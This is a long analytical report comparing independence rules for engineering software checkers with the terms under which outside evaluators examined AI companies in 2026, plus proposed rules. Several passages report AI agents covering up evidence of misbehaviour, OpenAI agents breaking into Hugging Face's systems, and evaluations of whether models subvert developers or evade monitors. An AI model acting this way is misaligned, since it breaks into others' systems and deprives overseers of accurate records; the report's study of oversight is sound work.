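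Outside checkers also take longer to give feedback, as the Air Force told the National Research Council committee, and meanwhile the developers keep building on the mistake. The 61508 Association says an assessment takes the same work whether it happens early or late, but a late one cannot prevent wasted effort. It complains that plant operators often schedule only the compulsory assessment just before start-up.

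Outsiders must also acquire knowledge that insiders already have. Under NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the IV&V programme's technical procedure, analysts build and maintain their own written account of the system, its goals and its environment. They must plan training, arrange access to proprietary data and apply for security clearances as early as possible because these take so long. An outsider who skips this preparation may check everything on the list but miss something that should have been on it. According to the 61508 Association, the most serious failures to comply tend to be in areas that nobody has addressed.

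Separate tools add cost, as the warhead simulation did. Money spent on a second simulator can't be spent on analysts, so duplicating a tool makes sense mainly when a defect in the shared one could hide dangerous errors.

Developers may also come to see the checkers as opponents. The 61508 Association advises an assessor who meets a defensive team to be less critical and more understanding. This probably helps get people to share documents and admit doubts, but it is risky if the assessor also softens the findings, because the team could learn that taking offence makes criticism go away.

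### The case for closer integration

These drawbacks have led many engineers to favour checkers who work beside the developers. The National Research Council committee itself thought V&V was most valuable for the interaction between the two groups, which lets them build in quality from the start. By this argument, it is more useful for a resident analyst to mention a fault informally during design than to report it formally a year later. Residents also learn the system faster and can ask about anything they don't understand.

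The counterargument is that familiarity changes what people notice. The committee warned that a team embedded with the developers could unconsciously approve a faulty group decision. Two results from outside engineering support this a little. Factory auditors who returned to the same site recorded slightly fewer violations, and agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments could not tell how much their role had biased them.

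Much of the disagreement disappears if the delay and expense of each kind of separation are counted separately. Technical separation causes most of both, because the analysts have to learn the system afresh and duplicate tools. Managerial and financial separation mainly change who signs the contract and who receives the report, and neither stops an analyst from attending the developers' meetings. NASA's procedure works roughly this way. Its analysts belong to a separate organisation, but they attend the project's reviews, and their managers are supposed to promote technical exchange with the developers. Even the committee's "classical" form, which keeps all three separations, typically involves a close working relationship with the developers.

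Frequent contact with developers can still weaken analysts' technical independence, regardless of how the analysts are funded. NASA's analysts have some protection because they keep their own description of the system and can compare the developers' explanations with it. How well this works depends on whether they write that description before hearing the developers' version many times.

### What the gradings rest on

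Committees of engineers set these levels mainly by judgement. The IEC states in its foreword that its technical decisions express, as nearly as possible, an international "consensus of opinion". Sammarco and Fries say that safety standards are built on expertise and on lessons from deaths, injuries and near misses. This is evidence, but it comes mostly from failures, so it has the same weakness as the accident reports.

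NASA's handbook supports its rule in much the same way. It cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 after a mix-up of units, and two other spacecraft or rockets lost to software errors. It also quotes a study of four recent projects at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which found that the project teams perceived concrete benefits from IV&V. Teams that have just been through IV&V may be reluctant to call it a waste, and the study did not compare their projects with similar ones that went without it.

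The 61508 Association cites one measurement, by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, in which specification errors caused almost half of serious control-system incidents. This is a good reason to assess specifications early, but it does not help in choosing between an independent department and an independent organisation.

Simple arithmetic supports requiring more checks as the stakes rise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a software fault has a 3% chance of destroying a mission, and that IV&V costs $5 million and would prevent a third of such losses. On a $1 billion mission, IV&V would save $10 million on average, twice its cost. On a $100 million mission, it would save only $1 million and wouldn't be worth buying. If it prevented only a tenth of the losses, it would save $3 million on the larger mission, which is also less than its cost. The right threshold therefore depends on how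 many serious faults the checkers catch that the developers would have missed, which is the quantity engineers know least about.

The finer steps have even less support. Arthur and colleagues' experiment on IV&V gives no evidence on the difference between I2 and I3. Researchers could learn something by sorting assessors' verdicts (acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection) by how independent the assessors were, as others have done with factory audits, but the results would be biased because riskier systems get more independent assessors. A better test would be to have an in-house department and an outside organisation assess the same SIL 3 systems and to compare their findings. The standard already allows either to assess these systems, so the test need not reduce anyone's protection.

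## The terms on which outside evaluators worked at AI companies in 2026

Rules for aircraft software specify how independent a checker has to be, but outside evaluators of AI systems had no such rule in 2026, so they negotiated terms with each company they examined. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said there were still no standards for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The terms varied widely, even at the same company a few weeks apart.

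*Embedded evaluators* work for an outside employer and go into the company to see its internal systems. In 1993, Leveson's committee used "embedded IV&V" for nearly the opposite arrangement, the least independent form, in which checkers belong to the developer's own organisation and report to its managers. Daily contact with developers can still bias today's embedded evaluators, as it could the embedded teams of 1993.

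### The engagements

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was the evaluator in most of these arrangements. It studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the unedited text of the model's reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

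From 21 July to 11 August, the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its report of 5 November estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

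On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce would assess its models and safety tests, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

The most generous arrangement was at Anthropic. In October the company gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This was separate from the study of AI-accelerated research, which was also under way at Anthropic that month.

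These case reports show what terms the companies accepted, but not how much any one term changed the findings, because nobody assigned the terms at random or repeated the evaluators' work.

### What the evaluators could examine

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the benefits of third-party assessment. That protection depends on whether evaluators can choose what to examine, use their own methods and ask their own questions.

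| Engagement | Who chose the scope | Tools and devices | Staff the evaluators could question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR, after working out the process with the companies | METR's own tests on the companies' models | Mainly written information from the companies |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | By agreement: one monitoring system | OpenAI's devices, which stayed on its premises | Some technical staff |
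| METR on AI-accelerated research at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR, which focused on a few main questions | METR's analysis of Anthropic's data | Anthropic staff, in interviews |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | METR, across risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic's laptops and internal tools | Staff, whom Anthropic encouraged to share information |
| OpenAI's November agreements | OpenAI and each evaluator, by agreement | Largely OpenAI's, though Goodfire brings its own platform | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI approves |

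In every case, the evaluators were different people from the developers. None of them could build a second version of the system, as a contractor once did to check the targeting software for a nuclear warhead. They had to study the company's own models and records, usually on its equipment. OpenAI had someone accompany the METR and Redwood researchers on site. The escort probably had little effect on their ability to spot a fault, but an escort learns which questions the evaluators are asking, and staff may speak less freely with an escort present.

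The November agreements narrowed the scope further. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the blogger thezvi points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. The control board placed similar limits on Intermetrics during the Shuttle programme.

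Apollo will send six people for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Claims this specific are useful because one counterexample can refute them. But Apollo can investigate only the models, time periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). A model could therefore misbehave in a period Apollo never examines. OpenAI may also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo's reports will at least list the questions it could not assess.

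Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour after training. It is the only one of the four evaluators whose main task is to assess the company's own checks.

Evaluators' tools can also reintroduce shared blind spots. A large training run produces far more records than a few people can read, so evaluators have a strong reason to delegate some of the analysis to AI agents. AI companies give METR free tokens for using their models, and METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. An agent built on a company's own model may miss the same things in the company's records as the company's monitors do, especially when those monitors are also AI models.

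The experiments on AI judges give some reason to worry about this, since the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Using another company's model would help only if its errors were different, and a company that doesn't let its laptops leave the building is unlikely to let a rival's model process its secrets. Evaluators could measure the problem by planting known faults in the records.

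The records may be unreliable. In October, METR warned that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the observability tools that record what agents do as security-critical infrastructure (listed among METR's updates). An evaluator who relies on the company's logs has the same gaps in evidence as the company, much as both sides on the Shuttle relied on one compiler.

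### What the public could read

Managerial independence includes the freedom to report. The companies restricted this freedom mostly through *redaction rights*, the power to remove information from a report before publication.

| Engagement | Who could redact | Whether evaluators could disclose redactions | What evaluators could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Each company, for its own non-public information | Yes, though METR noted only those it thought highly relevant | A full report that no company had a right to approve |
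| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | No | A broad summary; OpenAI received a 61-page report |
| METR on AI-accelerated research at Anthropic | Anthropic, for any non-public information | Yes | Overall conclusions about risk, with much of the evidence removed |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Yes, and METR can dispute them in public | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without a veto |
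| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential information | Yes, including the effect on Apollo's conclusions | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limits |

These terms did not improve steadily over the year. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve METR's text, which METR counted as progress over earlier arrangements. A month after that report, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and its post about the evaluation needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the post. The monitoring pilot followed in July, with redactions that METR and Redwood could not reveal.

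A hidden redaction is more harmful than a marked one because readers do not know which conclusions to treat with caution. In the monitoring pilot, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything or, if it had, whether the material was important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

METR's usual safeguard is a short statement about redactions. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), opens with an assurance that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers still have to trust the evaluators' judgement of what is important, but the evaluators saw the missing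 material.

METR could not give this assurance in the November report on Anthropic. In a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR explained that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions of this importance.

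METR concluded that it had seen no sign of a major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible obstacles, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), so outsiders can't check whether METR overlooked one. A second group of readers would have been valuable because METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

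Apollo's agreement is better in one respect, because OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This will be hard to enforce, since an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model is often confidential too. According to thezvi, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, so the work is closer to expert help for the developers than to independent checking. It may still make the models safer.

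Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

### Who paid

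METR has worked on the same financial terms in every engagement. Donors and a small contract from the European AI Office fund it. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it would accept gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

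This satisfies the 1993 definition of financial independence, because the company under examination cannot cut the evaluators' budget. The free tokens are an exception, because a company that withdrew them would raise METR's costs. Barnes listed free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several companies provided it for research even when METR was not evaluating them. METR could presumably use its donations to buy tokens for public models, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that a company refused to share.

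The funding of the other evaluators at OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with computing power for their tests. Goodfire has had a closer commercial connection, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Its refusal is a sign of independence, but a firm has something to lose by annoying a client that may want to buy it, even if the client pays it no fee.

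The grades below use the 1993 definitions. *Strong* means the company gave up nearly all control, *partial* means it kept some, and *weak* means it kept most.

| Engagement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Partial: own tests, but many facts came from the companies | Partial: no approval of the text, but redactions and silent exit | Strong, except for free tokens |
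| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Partial: own attacks on the system, on OpenAI's devices | Weak: redactions that nobody could disclose | Strong for METR, except for free tokens; unclear for Redwood |
| METR on AI-accelerated research at Anthropic | Partial: own analysis of Anthropic's data | Partial: free conclusions, with much of the evidence redacted | Strong, except for free tokens |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Partial: wide access, on Anthropic's systems | Fairly strong: narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Strong, except for free tokens |
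| OpenAI's November agreements | Partial: agreed models, periods and questions | Partial for METR and Apollo; weak for Goodfire and Transluce | Strong for METR, except for free tokens; unclear for the others |

The grades are judgements, and the managerial ones could reasonably be harsher. In classical IV&V a customer hires the checkers, but these engagements had no equivalent. The company being checked decided which evaluators to let in and whether to invite them back.

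### Dependence on access

An evaluator who needs a company's continued permission to see its systems has a reason to please the company, even if the evaluator is unpaid. METR acknowledged this pressure in a footnote to the Frontier Risk Report, writing that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions.

The largest concession was that a company could withdraw for any reason, at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Four companies stayed to the end. Readers would not know if another had withdrawn after seeing an embarrassing private report. The published record could therefore look better than the full one even if everything in it were true, as happened when drug companies published their successful trials and left out the others.

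METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. Companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not mention each case because it judged their effect on the conclusions too small. It avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment.

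That last practice is partly ordinary caution, since any careful author leaves out claims that are hard to defend. But the evaluator is also thinking about its relationship with the company when it decides what to leave out. If unflattering claims need stronger evidence than flattering ones, the report will favour the company even though each omission is reasonable. METR stands by its conclusions, and it disclosed all of this voluntarily, which is a good reason to take its other statements about its limits seriously. But like the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments, METR may not know how large the effect is.

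DeAngelo's model of auditors fits this case if future access takes the place of future fees. An evaluator spends weeks learning a company's systems and agreeing on terms, and loses most of that investment if the company ends the relationship. This gives the evaluator a reason to stay silent about problems, but its reputation would suffer if someone exposed that silence.

METR's reputation is valuable because it has worked with five large AI companies and its donors pay for credible findings. A scandal at one company would hurt it everywhere. But exposure is unlikely when nobody outside the company can see the evidence, so heavy redaction weakens the only restraint in the model.

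During negotiations in October, companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, to stop secrets from leaking to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If the rule covered whole organisations and not only individuals, each evaluator would have just one client, which would make it more dependent on that company.

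### When METR disagreed in public

METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim.

METR's main complaint was about a survey of Anthropic staff on how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

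METR followed good practice in publishing its review. It released both the original and an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, explained the differences, and recommended the original. Readers could therefore see what the company's response had changed. But the review left a gap in how it handled non-public evidence, on which Anthropic's argument relied substantially. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

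METR later said that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", having seen a private version and other internal data, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outside reader could not have found the understatement, because that required comparing the public text with what Anthropic knew.

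METR criticized the February report in May and kept its access. Anthropic brought in METR staff for 11 weeks from August and gave six of them employee-level access in October. This is evidence that evaluators need not flatter companies to survive, but it is limited because METR had endorsed the report's main conclusion, so its criticism did Anthropic fairly little harm. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast may even have been commercially welcome, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

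Companies also choose among evaluators, and refusals leave little public record. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). It promised to give wide-ranging access to the evaluator that had investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Anthropic may have had good reasons for this preference, but as long as companies choose their evaluators, the public cannot tell whether a company chose one for its skill or because the company was more comfortable with it.

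### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Two former employees link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with evaluators, but OpenAI denies this.

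Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI may have been enforcing a genuine confidentiality rule. But other employees may still conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous, and that belief could silence them even if it is wrong, as fear of retaliation may have done at Boeing.

Apollo's terms make the fear matter more. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so the employee cannot quietly pass on a warning without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Anthropic, by contrast, encouraged its employees to treat the six METR researchers like colleagues who work on alignment,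 according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff.

### Trade secrets and the promise of employee-like access

The companies defend their limits mainly as a way to protect trade secrets. An evaluator working inside a company could carry valuable methods to a rival, deliberately or by accident. To reduce this risk, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and shares the most sensitive facts about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who use codenames (METR (2026)). In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

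Anthropic's second argument concerns safety. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions in the November report made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the information commercially sensitive.

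The argument is plausible, and it also suits Anthropic, because the redaction that protects the public also protects the company's lead. It justifies keeping the details from competitors, but is a much weaker reason to keep them from a second group of evaluators under the same confidentiality rules, who could check METR's reading of the evidence without publishing it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators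 it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports from newer evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve full texts, and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

By November Anthropic had come closer to the promise, at least for METR, but it still withheld customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needed approval to publish.

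Critics thought OpenAI's November agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Slack messages would show what staff told each other before anyone prepared an answer for an evaluator. Internal messages of this kind exposed doubts within Boeing about the 737 MAX.

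Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled watching evaluators negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why those talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, countered that the company was opening some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson said OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time.

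The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, since employees do not need permission to speak to most of their colleagues. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agreements support the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a different commitment in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI may well be meeting that lower standard. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin considered the projects reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

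According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap may matter more than the missing Slack account. NASA's formally independent advisory panel had a similar gap before the Challenger accident. Transluce's planned second assessment, about eight weeks in early 2027, would come closest to filling the gap because it would look at how test results affect OpenAI's model release decisions.

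## Proposed independence rules for AI evaluators and objections to them

By the end of 2026, evaluators, academics and regulators had drafted rules that could replace the terms evaluators were negotiating separately with each AI company. Most of these rules are voluntary. They cover money more thoroughly than the older engineering standards, but critics say they miss the conflicts of interest that are most likely in a small field where people change jobs often.

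### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed independence rules for *notified bodies*, the approved organisations that assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric ones, before they are sold. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the company that makes the system, anyone else with an economic interest in it, and the company's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not help to design or market such systems, and it may not do consulting that compromises its judgement. But the company chooses and pays its notified body, as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the trial.

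The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, through its AI Office rather than through notified bodies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluations. Because those experts would not need the company's permission or money, they would come closer to classical IV&V than any evaluator did in 2026.

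The Commission has also drafted rules on what its evaluators could see. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the draft covers model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

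Martino Lena objects that access alone leaves important decisions to the companies. They still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. IEC 61508 has a similar weakness, because a project's own risk analysis determines how independent its assessor must be. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of the companies' choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

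Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign it must use independent external evaluators, including after a model's release, unless they cannot find qualified ones. As of January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* listed Meta and the Chinese companies among those that had not signed.

The AI Office is working out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. At a workshop in July, it presented a proposed scoring system for evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the company's "managerial, financial or operational influence", which is close to the 1993 definition. The AI Office chose the experts partly for their experience of doing evaluations, so it will probably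 score some of the organisations that advised it. According to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop, the criteria cover only evaluators that companies hire, not experts the Commission appoints.

Rules for embedded evaluators are at an earlier stage. The AI Office plans a workshop for January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves open who should grade these evaluators, when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate.

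The Code also covers internal checkers. Signatories must make someone responsible for risk assurance and provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The company's own management oversees this arrangement, so it resembles internal IV&V.

As of September 2026, no law in the United States required outside evaluation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reviews state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord in September that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is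 voluntary, so each company can choose its evaluator and decide how much to show it.

### What the companies want from outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI companies, lists three purposes for third-party assessment: to confirm a company's evaluations or safety claims, to make the methods more robust by adding independence, and to supplement the company's expertise. It describes internal teams assessing a model's capabilities and then the safeguards, with outsiders supporting them "where appropriate".

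A company can gain expertise and better methods from outsiders who publish nothing, because these benefits come from technical separation. Outside confirmation also requires managerial separation, because readers learn little from an evaluator's agreement if the company could have blocked a disagreement or chosen not to invite the evaluator at all. Much of the dispute over the rules below is about whether evaluators work mainly for the company or for the public.

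### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum started in December 2025 with eight members, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and now has twelve. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluation to count as independent. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports.

Under the proposed rules, the company that makes the system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. It may pay the evaluator, but the payment must not depend on the results. Evaluators choose their own methods and must disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

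SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has explained how it applies these conditions. It asks some for-profit companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses which companies pay. Developers see a report before publication so that they can identify confidential information, but they cannot redact a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. METR and Redwood had no right to tell readers this in their pilot at OpenAI.

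AEF-1 cannot make a company give evaluators enough time. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four, NPR reports. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed all this, so readers could give the result less weight, but nobody ran the tests it left out.

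Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and wants laws that require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### The letter on embedded evaluators

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026. Its financial conditions are stricter than those of AEF-1. The letter says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, that no payment or reward should depend on the evaluator's findings, and that evaluators need funding that will continue after an unflattering report.

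For managerial independence, the signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits and a direct line to the company's board. Companies could redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. For technical independence, the signatories want each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and give them the same access as its own highly privileged staff.

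Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, announced days before the letter, would have difficulty meeting the conditions. Accenture's evaluators were to have employee-like access at Anthropic, but Accenture also has a business promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. According to NPR, neither firm's press release addressed this conflict. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo would fail the condition on direct, candid conversations with staff, because OpenAI approves which employees Apollo talks to.

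The letter is not binding, and its signatories want such conditions standardised and enforced. Some of them run organisations that would do the evaluations, so they would benefit from demand for this work. But some of the conditions they asked for, such as the ban on other commercial work for the companies, restrict their own business.

### Assurance levels and cooling-off periods

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for greater auditor independence when the public needs more confidence, as the engineering standards do. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

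| Level | Length and rough cost | What an audit could detect | Independence of the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Cooling-off periods, varied income, disclosed terms |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Payment from someone other than the company; an oversight body reads the full report |
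| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies, and describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as infeasible for now. The rule that someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor therefore starts at a level that no auditor can yet reach. Paying auditors from another source needs no new technology, so there is no obvious reason to wait. The paper partly accepts this, since it calls for progress on new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

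*Cooling-off periods* would require people to wait before auditing an AI company they used to work for, or before taking a job at one they have audited. The paper does not specify a length. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has not recently worked for the company. The lead auditor should also hold no direct shares in the company, but other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them.

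Limits on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client would be hard to apply to AI. Other professions usually start to worry when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To stay below 15%, an auditor whose clients pay equal fees would need at least seven, about as many as there are leading AI companies. The paper therefore suggests that the limit may have to be higher. The companies' idea of barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once would make the problem worse.

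The paper also proposes that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A new body, modelled on the one that inspects US audit firms, would oversee the auditors.

### Grading shared models and evidence

None of these proposals deals in detail with an evaluator who uses the company's own AI to examine the company. Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed the grading scheme that uses the lowest of three scores in September 2026, and one of those scores covers this problem.

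| Score | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and audited system share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | Anyone: it is the system's own account |
| 1 | A team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody afterwards, because outsiders witness the records |
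| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, or the checks are ones that anyone can rerun | Not even the provider: secure hardware certifies the records as they are made |

An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 0 overall if it ran the company's model on the company's own account of events. If a company or auditor withholds information about its model, the score for shared components is at most 1. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the opinion.

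Hiring an auditor that uses another company's model helps less than the scores suggest. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were only about as useful as two independent ones. They calculate from this that up to 46% of misses may have a common cause. The range assumed in IEC 61508 for electronic components of different designs is about 0.5% to 5%. The judges were grading text, not auditing, so the 46% figure may not apply to auditors, but errors also overlapped heavily in the other experiments on language models.

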